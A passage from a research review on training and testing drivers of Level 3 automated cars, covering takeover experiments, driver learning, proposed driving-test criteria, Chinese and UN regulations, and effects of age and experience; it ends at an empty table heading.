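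Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second. This makes sense if training mainly substitutes for the experience of a first takeover, because by the second situation the unprepared drivers had also been through one.

The researchers also measured takeover quality by the minimum time to collision. Drivers with no preparation and those who had only experienced a request came closer to a collision in the first situation than in the second. Overall, a description improved the first takeover more than experience did. Perhaps drivers who had experienced a request without explanation recognised the signal but did not know what else to expect. If the result holds up, it matters in practice because a page of text costs far less than a simulator session.

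A later experiment gave less support to descriptions. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi randomly assigned 84 people (average age 24) to four groups. One group had no training, and the other three had a tour of about an hour. All the tours covered the car's sensors and limits, the effects of distraction and overtrust, and examples of urgent and routine takeovers. One group only watched and read the material on video. The other two practised takeovers in virtual-reality headsets, one with a handheld game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

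In the simulator, participants watched a nature documentary while the car drove. When another car blocked the lane ahead, they received a takeover request with a ten-second time budget. The table shows their scores on a knowledge test before the drive and their times at the first urgent request.

| Preparation | Knowledge score | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.63 s | 2.23 s |
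| Video | 46% | 3.72 s | 1.35 s |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 63% | 2.94 s | 0.53 s |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.83 s | 0.95 s |

The video shortened the first takeover by almost a second, and either form of virtual reality shortened it by about another 0.8 seconds. The two virtual-reality groups did not differ significantly, but with 21 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a gap of about 0.7 seconds or more.

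Training also made takeover times vary less between drivers. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would have taken 6.9 seconds without preparation, but 3.5 seconds after practice with the game controller. Training may therefore help the slowest drivers most.

The untrained drivers soon caught up. At their first request before a motorway exit, they took 4.17 seconds to respond, compared with 2.97 seconds for the group that had practised with a wheel and pedals. By their third such request, the untrained drivers took 2.81 seconds, so two requests had reduced their response time about as much as an hour of training had for the other group.

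It is less clear that the trained drivers took over more safely. A driver who takes over in 2.83 seconds has 7.2 of the ten available seconds left for the manoeuvre, while one who takes 4.63 seconds has 5.4. Yet the type of training had no significant overall effect on the minimum time to collision. At the first urgent takeover, the video group did no better on this measure than the untrained group, which conflicts with the earlier finding that a description helps. Ebnali and colleagues suggest that drivers in the two experiments may have been given different descriptions of takeovers.

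Only the group that had practised with a wheel and pedals kept the car steadier in its lane after the first urgent request. Its members knew about as much as the game-controller group and responded about as fast, so their advantage probably came from practising the actual movements, though they may just have been more used to steering a simulated car. The other groups no longer did worse after the second urgent takeover, by which time they too had driven with the wheel and pedals. Measuring a few minutes of manual driving before the first request would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

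Earlier studies also found that practice makes drivers faster. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) trained people to use a highly automated car that could overtake and brake by itself, and Roberts and Ebadi report that this improved their response times in an emergency. Sportillo and colleagues (2018) had good results with virtual reality training, both for takeover time and for participants' opinions of the system. But among people who used virtual reality with a wheel and pedals in Ebnali and colleagues' experiment, 43% reported moderate or severe disorientation and 38% reported dizziness, so some customers trained this way at a car dealer would need time to recover before driving home.

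### What practice adds to explanation

Because the virtual-reality tours combined explanation with practice, they cannot show how much practice contributes by itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, compared explanation alone with explanation plus practice. They tested 48 drivers in China who had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver assistance. The drivers received one of three kinds of training, with 16 people in each group:

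- The baseline training, called BA, covered only the basics of using the system.
- KA, for knowledge and attitude, used real crashes to explain the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, including legal liability under Chinese law. It also taught drivers how a demanding task can slow their return to driving.
- KAP added practice to the KA training. Drivers learned to look up and scan the key areas around the car, switch off the automation with the controls or a button, and then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They practised this four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt.

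Each driver then took over four times in a simulator, ahead of roadworks or dense fog, with a time budget of six or ten seconds. Until each request came, they did sums or a memory task on a screen.

The KA group took over 0.85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, and the KAP group 0.82 seconds sooner. Explaining the limits and responsibilities apparently sped up the response by itself, and practice added nothing detectable. However, the margins of error are nearly half a second, so practice could still have a modest benefit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez that also found shorter takeover times after training on drivers' responsibilities than after training on the system's limits.

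Practice may have made the takeovers smoother and less stressful. On average, the KAP drivers stayed 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline drivers. Their heart rates rose 0.7 beats per minute less, and they rated their workload 2.4 points lower on a 20-point scale. The differences in lane position and heart rate are small, and both only just reached statistical significance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the KAP drivers also kept their lane better than the KA drivers, but that difference was not significant. The type of training did not detectably affect how hard drivers braked.

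Both kinds of fuller training also changed what drivers did before the request. The KA group spent 10.7 percentage points more of the time looking at the road ahead than the baseline group, and the KAP group 13.1 points more. The KAP drivers also completed fewer sums. Some of the gain in takeover time may therefore have come from drivers being less absorbed in the task rather than better at taking over. The researchers could have tested this by issuing requests only when drivers were looking at the screen.

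If trained drivers respond sooner because they watch the road more, they give up some of the freedom to look away that a Level 3 car is supposed to offer. The benefit of training may also shrink as they get used to the car, because drivers tend to pay less attention to the road over repeated drives, even when every takeover goes well.

All 48 drivers had responded to one takeover request in a practice drive before their training. The results therefore show the benefit of training for drivers who have already experienced a takeover, and it could be larger or smaller for drivers who have never had a request.

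### Checking before taking control

Ordinary use may teach drivers to handle the controls without teaching them to check the traffic. In 2019, Burnett and colleagues had people commute in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. The drivers generally controlled the car better after handovers as the week went on, but they put less effort into understanding what was happening around them and continued their other activities for longer each day.

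To address this, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, developed a routine called CHAT, which stands for "check, assess, take over". After a takeover request, the driver should:

1. Check their own readiness, look for hazards, and look in all the mirrors and the blind spot.
2. Assess the car's position, the road, the traffic situation and what to do next.
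3. Take over the steering wheel and pedals.

Shaw and colleagues hope that the routine will become automatic, like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that learner drivers memorise. They taught it in a 15-minute slide presentation with recorded commentary, which also explained Level 3 automation and the driver's role. In one exercise, trainees looked at a takeover from above and picked out the vehicles they would need to check. The commentary then gave the correct answers.

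The researchers tested the routine on 24 experienced drivers. Eleven received the CHAT training, and the other 13 spent the same 15 minutes with a user manual modelled on Tesla's. Both groups also had a short practice drive with a takeover, so the difference between them was not due to only one group having experienced a takeover request.

In the test, the simulated car drove itself along a dual carriageway for about ten minutes. It then gave the driver 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown. As the 60 seconds began, another car came up close behind. The driver could see it in the mirrors until manual driving resumed and it dropped back. After taking over, the driver had to change lanes and leave at the next exit.

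| Measure | CHAT | User manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Average mirror checks from the notice to manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car close behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Average time from the notice to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Average time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

The mirror checks partly measure obedience, because the CHAT group had just learned that it should make them. Noticing the car close behind is a better test, because the trained drivers picked up important information that most of the other drivers missed. The groups differed by 68 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 28 to 85), so the true difference is probably large even though the experiment was small.

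The CHAT drivers also spent two seconds longer preparing for the lane change, and used that time to check the road and mirrors. This would have counted as worse performance in an experiment that scored only speed.

Shaw and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in lane position, acceleration, minimum time to collision or other measures of how well they drove after taking over. They suspect the takeover was too ordinary to reveal a difference, and point out that the training taught no control skills. The car behind also dropped back when the driver took over, so the drivers who had seen it had little chance to benefit. If it had pulled into the next lane instead, the checks might have prevented a collision.

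CHAT seems best suited to routine handovers. Sixty seconds is ample time for its four checks and four assessments, but a driver seven seconds from a crash may have to brake before finishing them. The CHAT group took 7.3 seconds just to look at the road, though the experiment did not include an emergency, in which they would surely have looked sooner. Drivers who have learned to complete every check before touching the controls might even lose time in an urgent takeover, so a shorter version for those cases would be worth testing.

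### Effects on trust

Training has no consistent effect on trust. In the experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, trust rose in all four groups after they used the system, but the group with no preparation trusted it most both before and after. In the experiment by Ebnali and colleagues, the untrained group trusted the car less than the two virtual-reality groups did after the first part of the test. Its average rating then rose from 3.73 to 5.18, and by the end the groups no longer differed significantly. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their three groups.

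The timing of the questionnaires may explain some of this disagreement. Ebnali and colleagues asked for ratings only after an urgent takeover, which the untrained group had not learned to expect. Hergeth and colleagues also asked beforehand, when drivers who had not been told about takeover requests had less reason to doubt the car. Describing these requests to drivers may therefore reduce trust at first but make a later request less alarming. But timing cannot explain why Hergeth and colleagues' unprepared drivers still trusted the system most after two takeovers.

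Training can also improve drivers' behaviour without changing how much they trust the car. Wang and colleagues' trained groups watched the road more than the baseline group, although their trust was similar. In the CHAT experiment, trust did not change in the trained group but rose in the group that read the manual, who also became keener to use the automation. Most of them had not noticed the car close behind, so the drive seemed uneventful to them and raised their trust without making them better informed.

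### How far the results apply to real drivers

Drivers in the virtual-reality, KAP, CHAT and system-limits experiments were trained and tested in the same visit. Ebnali and colleagues offered a 30-minute break, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects. People tested so soon after training still remember the instructions and can guess that the researchers want to see them applied. A new owner may wait weeks or months for a first urgent request, and may have forgotten some of the training by then.

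The simulator results may also overstate how quickly untrained drivers catch up, because these drivers received their next request within the same session and could learn quickly from experience. If requests are months apart on the road, untrained drivers will catch up much more slowly, and a trained driver's advantage could last longer than it did in the experiments, provided the trained driver remembers what to do.

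The tests also resembled the training. Ebnali and colleagues used the same kinds of transition in their tours as in their test, and Roberts and Ebadi used the same kinds of system limit. Wang and colleagues' KAP group practised answering requests and then answered more of them in the test. Research on airline pilots has shown that this kind of similarity can make predictable practice look better than it is. None of the three experiments on virtual reality, KAP and CHAT included a silent failure, so they cannot show whether trained drivers would notice a car drifting out of its lane.

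Ebnali and colleagues compared an hour of training with no training, so some of the benefit may have come from spending an hour thinking about automated cars. The placebo group in the system-limits experiment and the participants who read the manual in the CHAT experiment are fairer comparisons because they also received some training.

Studies fairly consistently find that trained drivers take over faster than untrained or baseline drivers, by about 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. Most of the evidence that training improves takeover quality concerns where drivers looked and how steadily they held their lane, and the improvements in lane-keeping were small or brief. A better test would be to bring trained and untrained drivers back after several months, give them an unfamiliar hazard with another car in the blind spot, and count how many steer into that car. Including a group whose only training was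 reading a description would show whether reading alone is enough.

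## What instruction drivers receive and how a driving test could assess them

Researchers train drivers in experiments, but people who buy a car with automation mostly teach themselves. Nearly all the evidence on how they learn concerns driver assistance and partial automation, which are far more common than Level 3.

### How drivers learn

In a survey of American drivers, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that almost three-quarters of people who had bought a new or used car had tried to learn about its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Most did so by driving with the system or consulting the owner's manual.

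*Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier focus groups in which owners consulted the manual only when they needed to look something up. Over 75% had received some instruction at a dealership, but fewer than 17% described it as formal. Auto Express' *Drivers baffled by in-car safety assistance systems* covers a survey in Britain in which 40% of drivers said they had not received enough information about these systems when buying their car.

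*Exploring the Learning Strategies of Drivers Using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* found through interviews with 23 experienced American users of partial automation that they learned mainly by trial and error. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about rare failures. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which drivers' understanding improved over six months of use but never reached the level of drivers given brief formal instruction.

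Some owners also learn from each other. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system described online posts and videos that warned them about difficult situations before they encountered any on the road. These warnings can cover failures a driver has never experienced, but they may be out of date after a software update.

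People who drive someone else's car receive the least instruction. In the American survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that most of the cars people had borrowed or rented had adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that a majority of these drivers had used the systems. Yet most had not read about them in the manual, and few had talked to anyone about them. Greatbatch and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding that someone other than the registered owner was driving about two in five of the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If the same is true of automated cars, training every registered owner would miss about 40% of the drivers in such crashes. Some of those drivers may be relatives who use the car every day, so they may still learn something from the owner.

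### Getting drivers to use training

Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether drivers would use training without being told to. Participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and were told to use its partial automation. Half could watch a training video on the car's screen while parked. A recorded voice offered the other half short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

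More than 80% of the drivers with access to the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. This may be less because of the format than because drivers were invited to take the lessons but had to seek out the other materials themselves. Offering the video automatically before the car leaves its parking space would be a simple way to test this.

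After the drive, 66% to 74% of participants, depending on the type of training, said they would use it in a rental car. Given how few renters read the manual, these answers are probably optimistic. The researchers had also chosen a route with light traffic and placed the lessons where they judged it safe to listen. They did not measure whether the lessons improved anyone's driving.

### The case for minimum training

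Advocates of minimum training for drivers often point to aviation. Airlines also began by lengthening their manuals. A Boeing 727 operations manual had 342 pages in 1970, and the manual for an Airbus A320 now has about 2,700. Advanced autopilots spread to about half the airline fleet between 1983 and 1996 without lowering the crash rate. The rate fell to its present level around the time airlines began teaching pilots how automation affects their attention and changes their job.

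On this view, a driver should know how the automation works, how people tend to behave when using it, and what remains the driver's job. For example, a splash of mud can disable the radar behind a car's grille, and people tend to overestimate how well they will take over from the automation. Teaching general principles would also help people who borrow or rent cars. A manufacturer that trains its customers well also protects them when they drive other companies' cars. The manufacturer doesn't receive the whole benefit of that training, which is an argument for a common standard.

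The timing does not prove that training made flying safer, and airlines also select their pilots and train them throughout their careers. American teenagers who took ordinary driver education did not seem to crash less often than those who did not. Advocates reply that many teenage crashes involve aggressive driving or alcohol, and that instruction may work better at correcting misunderstandings about automation.

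A minimum standard could also correct an imbalance in what training covers. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) reviewed 44 studies that trained drivers. Of the 19 that involved conditional automation, 15 explained how the system functioned, but only nine covered its limits and only eight covered the driver's responsibilities. The reviewers often had only a published description of the training, so they may have missed some content.

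### Eight driving assessors in a traffic jam

Knowing a system's rules does not guarantee a good takeover, so a driving test would need to examine what people do. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) recruited eight assessors from the CBR, the Dutch driving-test authority, to work out what examiners should look for. The assessors, who normally train new examiners, used a Level 3 system themselves and said aloud what they were thinking.

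A professional driver in the front of a Renault Espace simulated the automated system, and the assessors knew this. Each assessor sat in the back behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, a live view of the road on a large screen and two smaller screens for mirrors. When the "automation" was on, the driver stayed in the centre of the lane at no more than 60 km/h. The assessors took over by pressing two buttons on their wheel, after which the hidden driver drove normally, so the experiment could test how they judged a situation but not how well they steered or braked.

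An experimenter beside the assessor issued the takeover requests. Each request came with a sound and a coloured screen, orange for non-urgent and red for urgent. Some requests followed events that might be difficult for a real system to handle, such as roadworks or a motorcycle, and others could come at random.

The main part of each drive lasted 73 minutes on average. Across all drives, there were 54 non-urgent takeover requests and 34 urgent ones, four of which began as non-urgent and escalated. A new request came about every seven minutes. The assessors also took over 43 times without a request.

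The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro language model to sort the transcribed remarks into five themes and then checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other language models produced broadly similar themes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the themes to propose what a driving test should cover:

| What assessors described | What a candidate would have to show |
|---|---|
| Checking mirrors and blind spots as soon as a request came | A check all round the car before steering or braking |
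| Looking for the reason for the request | Finding the reason, or at least searching for it |
| Taking over unprompted when the car left large gaps or held up traffic | Recognising when to take over without a request |
| Confirming whether they or the system were driving | Checking the mode after each change and using the controls reliably |
| Watching the road while the system drove | Visible monitoring, or a spoken commentary |

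The assessors had reasons for these habits. One wanted to know whether anyone was close behind in case of hard braking. Another took over because other drivers might not understand why the car was going so slowly. A third pressed the buttons while the screen was still changing, got no response, and decided to wait a second next time.

It is unclear how widely the eight agreed, because Bazilinskyy and colleagues do not count how many expressed each theme. They quote three or four people for each one, and the others may or may not have agreed.

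The study's set-up may have produced some of the themes. Some takeover requests were random, so the assessors could not find a reason for them. The hidden driver had to stay below 60 km/h even when the surrounding traffic was faster, which gave the assessors more cause to intervene. Two of the experimenters often let situations such as a large gap ahead develop, and their participants took over unprompted especially often. Thinking aloud may also have kept participants attentive to the road.

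### Whether experts set the right standard

The assessors treated a Level 3 system much as if it were Level 2. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. Another acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Apart from a few lapses, such as one assessor's brief look at a phone, they kept watching the traffic.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that this is the right standard for a test, even if few people will meet it after the test. They compare it to flying, where pilots must master manual flight before they learn to manage advanced autopilots. Drivers would similarly have to demonstrate active supervision before being allowed to look away.

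However, a Level 3 driver most needs to be able to stop reading and understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, rather than to supervise the system. Someone who is reading cannot notice that the gap ahead has grown, and the system does not require them to. The assessors rarely had to make sense of an unfamiliar scene because they had been watching all along, and a candidate who watched the road throughout the test could pass without doing so. An examiner could instead give the candidate a task on a screen and issue a takeover request partway through.

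The proposed check all round the car would need a shorter version for emergencies, as would the "check, assess, take over" routine. Examiners would have to decide which checks a candidate may skip in an urgent takeover and would need a safe way to stage such a takeover.

A Dutch driving test also lasts only about 30 minutes, so it could include only short periods of automation. If a candidate forgets to check the mirrors in three takeovers out of ten, an examiner who observes one takeover has a 70% chance of seeing no omission. With five takeovers, that chance falls to 0.7⁵, or 17%. But if a single omission meant failure, five takeovers would also fail 23% of candidates who forget only once in 20 takeovers. The examiner would therefore need several takeovers and a scoring rule that tolerates an occasional omission.

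A half-hour driving test is too short to show whether someone will become complacent after months of uneventful use. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest addressing complacency mainly in driver training. They also call for trials with more people, including ordinary drivers, before anyone sets a pass mark. Such trials should check whether drivers who score well go on to take over more safely.

In the United States, *Certified to Drive* (2025) proposes adding training and tests on partly automated cars to existing courses for new drivers, along with short official videos and documents. Britain has already updated its driving test to require candidates to follow a satnav, as the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) points out. But changing the test for new drivers would not affect people who already have a licence, unless they had to take another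 test before using the automation.

### Duties to inform, train and test

A government can require manufacturers to inform drivers, require someone to train them, or require drivers to pass a test. China has gone furthest towards requiring training, but its new rules still concentrate on manufacturers.

On 4 August 2026, China's industry ministry announced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Lin (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver can take over. Manufacturers must also explain the level of automation, the system's abilities and limits, how it controls the car and how the user's role changes.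 Besides the manual, they can use channels such as their website and the car's display.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists user training among the requirements of the standard it describes, but gives no minimum content and mentions no check on what drivers have learned. The tests it covers assess the car, whose system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver.

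A separate Chinese standard for Level 2 systems may affect many more people, and sooner. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for manuals and user training (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). Since the start of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars sold in China have had such systems.

A proposed revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law contains a more explicit duty to train. Article 102 of the draft, published in August 2026, would require manufacturers, importers or companies acting for them to train the owners and managers of automated vehicles. They would also have to supply clear manuals and videos on normal and emergency operation, disclose the conditions in which the system works, and avoid advertising that contradicts those conditions. As summarised in the guide, the training duty does not cover everyone who drives the car,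 so it could miss the borrowers and renters who now receive the least instruction.

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane-keeping systems like those the Dutch assessors tried, and limits where and how fast they can operate. It is in force in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties. Because it regulates vehicles rather than drivers, a country that wants drivers to prove their competence would have to change its licensing rules. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that traditional training and examinations do not cover the new skills that automated driving requires.

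Monitoring has one advantage over all three duties because it works for whoever is in the driver's seat. A camera may be able to detect that someone who borrowed the car has fallen asleep, even if they have never read the manual. But it cannot detect whether an awake driver understands a takeover request or will check the blind spot before changing lanes.

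## Whether age, driving experience and earlier use of driver assistance change the learning

Courses and driving tests usually set the same requirement for everyone, but a 70-year-old, a newly licensed driver and someone who has used cruise control for years may need different amounts of practice. Researchers have often compared how well such groups take over, but rarely how much each group improves from one takeover to the next. A group that performs worse overall may still improve as much as the others.

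### Starting slower and learning slower

Two groups differ in level if one takes over faster overall, and in learning if one improves more with each takeover. The invented times below, in seconds, show how either difference can exist without the other.

| Invented case | Younger, 1st and 5th takeover | Older, 1st and 5th takeover | Gap in averages | Gap in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers are slower but learn equally | 3.0, 2.0 | 3.6, 2.6 | 0.6 | None |
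| Older drivers start slower and learn more | 3.0, 2.4 | 3.4, 2.0 | None | 0.8 |
| Both start level and older drivers learn less | 3.3, 2.1 | 3.3, 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Averaging each driver's takeovers would show no effect of age in the middle case, although the older drivers improved more than twice as much. In the last case, it would show that older drivers were slower overall, but not that they started level with the younger drivers and then fell behind.

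To detect a difference in learning, researchers have to test for an interaction between group and repetition:

Difference in learning = (first time − later time) for older drivers − (first time − later time) for younger drivers

Whether older or younger drivers improve more can depend on whether improvement is measured in seconds or as a percentage. If older drivers' takeover times fall from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds and younger drivers' from 3.2 to 2.4, the older drivers improve by more seconds, but both groups cut their times by a quarter. Drivers who start out slower have more room to improve, so a larger improvement in seconds does not necessarily mean that they learn better.

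### Older and younger drivers

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time across their 129 studies, but that result concerns how quickly drivers take over, not how much they improve with practice. Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016) examined both in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*. They compared 36 drivers aged 60 or over with 36 aged 28 or under. Each driver had to deal with an obstacle on a simulated motorway three times, with no, medium and dense traffic.

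The two age groups took over equally fast, but older drivers braked harder and more often, and kept a longer time to collision. Dense traffic and a spoken side task affected both groups equally. Both groups improved between the first and last obstacle, with shorter takeover times, longer times to collision and gentler steering. Körber and colleagues concluded that the two groups adapted in the same way.

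The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference in learning. If takeover times vary by about 0.8 seconds, as in Gold's data, a study would need about 80 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference in gains. Fewer would be enough if some drivers are consistently slower than others, since comparing people with themselves removes that variation. But the whole gain from the first takeover to the third is only about 0.6 seconds by Gold's equation, so one age group could have learned much less than the other without the experiment detecting it.

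Clark and Feng (2017), in *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control*, gave drivers more practice and let them choose what to do while the car drove. They tested 17 people aged 18 to 35 (average 19.9) and 18 people aged 62 to 81 (average 70.4). Each driver took back control 12 times ahead of simulated roadworks, with either 7.5 or 4.5 seconds' notice. The figures below come from Clark's 2016 thesis, *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation*, which covers the same experiment. Response time here ends when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or a foot back on a pedal.

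| Measure | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Response time with 7.5 s notice | 2.32 s | 1.50 s |
| Response time with 4.5 s notice | 2.05 s | 2.09 s |
| Average speed just after the takeover | 65 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Time spent on other activities, out of about 20 minutes | 340 s | 182 s |

Overall, the age groups did not differ significantly in response time, but only the older drivers responded faster when they had more notice. The older drivers' average excludes two people who always had their hands and feet in place, or acted, before the notice came.

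The older drivers slowed down a great deal from the car's initial 72 km/h, and they braked much harder than the younger ones. They also strayed slightly less from the middle of the road. Clark suggests that they were driving more cautiously, but also considers that the hard braking may mean they were unprepared.

The older drivers may have kept up with the younger ones because their side tasks were lighter. They spent about half as long on other activities and mostly chatted to the experimenter, while the younger drivers used their phones. Having less to interrupt could have hidden slower reactions. But drivers who did more on the side responded about as fast as those who did less (1.95 and 2.03 seconds). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because drivers chose their own activities and the quicker ones may have felt able to do more.

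Other experiments have found that older drivers do worse despite their caution. In *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) and 40 younger ones (37.2) used partial automation in a simulator. The older group paid less attention to side tasks and was less drowsy, but took over more slowly and less steadily. Each driver faced one hazard after 7.5 minutes and another after 38.5 minutes, so if one group improved more by the second hazard, that could reflect resistance to fatigue as well as learning.

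*Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* also found, in a simulator experiment with 76 people, that older drivers took longer to respond and make decisions. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2022), which analysed the same experiment, reports that drivers had a 20-second time budget but were told to resume control as soon as they noticed the request. Telling drivers to hurry may expose an age difference in ability that would stay hidden if they set their own pace.

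Clark expected drivers to improve over the 12 takeovers, but neither age group did, so the experiment cannot show whether older drivers learn more slowly. The drivers may have had little left to learn. They had all practised handovers in a drive they could repeat, and the requests then came about every two minutes. The car also kept driving until the notice ran out, so responding quickly brought no advantage. Metz and colleagues likewise found no steady improvement when takeovers were easy.

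### Abilities that age may stand in for

People of the same age differ widely in memory and attention, and these abilities may matter more than age itself. *Highly automated driving* measured them in 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 and related them to the one critical takeover each driver faced. The drivers read scrolling text until two seconds before the request. A car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. Within three seconds, the nearer of these was in the blind spot. Fifty drivers hit at least one vehicle.

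The researchers compared 32,767 statistical models, one for every combination of 15 measures, and selected one that used five. For each of those five, the table shows how the odds of avoiding a collision changed in the model when a driver scored one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Change in odds of success |
|---|---|
| Remembering a sequence of positions | 56% higher |
| Tracking a moving ball with a mouse | 42% higher |
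| Distance driven per year | 24% higher |
| Ignoring distracting arrows | 30% lower |
| Cancelling a movement already under way | 34% lower |

Self-control was surprisingly harmful. One proposed explanation is that people who are good at shutting out distractions concentrated so well on the text that they were slow to switch back to the road. Good spatial memory, by contrast, may have helped drivers build a picture of the surrounding traffic in the few seconds available.

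The model classified 71% of drivers correctly, compared with 56% for predicting that every driver would succeed. Some of that improvement may be luck, because a search through thousands of models tends to find a few that fit the data by chance. The researchers shuffled the five chosen measures 10,000 times and never matched the model's accuracy, but this test does not correct for the search that selected those measures.

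Neither age nor years since passing the driving test was in the final model. This does not contradict the findings about people in their late sixties and seventies, because nobody in the sample was over 60. A single takeover also cannot show who learns fastest. Spatial memory might matter most at the first takeover, when everything is new, and less once a driver knows where to look. If so, practice would narrow the gap between drivers.

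### Years behind the wheel

Ordinary driving experience seems to improve takeover quality more than takeover time. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. Each driver faced two conflict scenarios. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration. This fits earlier research reviewed in *Highly automated driving*, in which experienced drivers took over better than novices but no faster.

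Dai and colleagues found that denser traffic shortened takeover times, contrary to earlier findings. They suggest that driving cultures may differ, so a result about novices from one country may not hold in another. They also identified two risky postures, turning the wheel sharply and taking over with one hand, which can leave the driver badly placed if the airbag goes off, a danger that can't be detected from the car's movements alone.

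Experienced drivers may also understand the traffic sooner. In 2016, Wright and colleagues found that they were quicker than inexperienced drivers to work out what was happening around them after a handover from a simulated Level 3 car. People can practise this skill whenever they drive manually, which may be why annual mileage helped to predict success while years since the driving test did not. Someone who passed the test 20 years ago but rarely drives has had little practice.

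Novices may gain more from each takeover than experienced drivers, because they are learning to read traffic as well as to use the car, or they may gain less, because they have too much to learn at once. The Chinese training experiment with first-year drivers showed that novices benefit from instruction, but it had no experienced group for comparison.

### Cruise control and the habits it teaches

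Adaptive cruise control gives drivers some practice in deciding when to intervene. In *Learning from experience*, Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014) tested 21 people who had used it and 10 who had not. In a simulator, another vehicle cut in ahead of them while they drove manually, with cruise control, and with cruise control plus automatic steering. Both groups tended to respond later with a system on, but the delay was smaller among experienced users. Adding automatic steering made no difference to either group.

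Larsson and colleagues infer that people learn both the system's limits and how to respond to hazards while using it. But they compared experienced users with novices rather than testing the same people before and after months of use. Merat and de Waard (2014), in *Human factors implications of vehicle automation*, point out that the experienced users were also older, so their advantage could partly reflect age or years of driving.

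Experience with adaptive cruise control did not protect drivers in a different emergency. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), 26 users and non-users of the system encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane on a simulated motorway. Both groups had a higher risk of collision when using the system than when driving manually. Users' safety margins were closely related to what they expected the system to do in that situation, but trust had no detectable influence.

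The type of hazard may explain the disagreement. Vehicles cut in frequently, so regular users have often watched the system deal with them and know when to step in. Few users have approached a stationary car in a motorway lane while using cruise control, so they may have learned only that their own car usually brakes.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 people with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance rose quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time the drivers had covered 185 km in about 3.5 hours. But they tended to forget the limits they had read about and never encountered. Drivers can therefore feel fully familiar with a system while knowing less about its rare failures than they did on the first day.

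Simulators may also exaggerate the delay that cruise control causes. Larsson's thesis, *Automation and the nature of driving*, reports that drivers on real roads responded faster to a vehicle cutting in when cruise control was on than when it was off. Drivers on the road can choose when to use the system, so they may switch it on mainly in traffic they find easy to handle.

Whether earlier use of driver assistance helps in a Level 3 car probably depends on how the takeover begins. Users of cruise control practise watching the car and acting without a request, which could help them with a silent failure if they are still looking at the road. But they also learn to wait and see whether the car will handle a situation. Merat and de Waard describe experienced users as trusting the system and intervening only at the last second, which leaves little time if it fails to brake. Cruise control also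 gives no practice in putting down a tablet and making sense of an unfamiliar scene, because its users are already steering and watching the road.

Partial automation is closer to Level 3, but its users may also bring a mix of good and bad habits. Mueller and colleagues' Tesla drivers learned to answer reminders faster but also looked away more. The study did not test them in an urgent Level 3 takeover, so it could not show which habit would matter there.

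### Who has tested learning itself

Most of these experiments compared averages, so their findings concern level. The table shows which comparison each one made.

| Source | Groups | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
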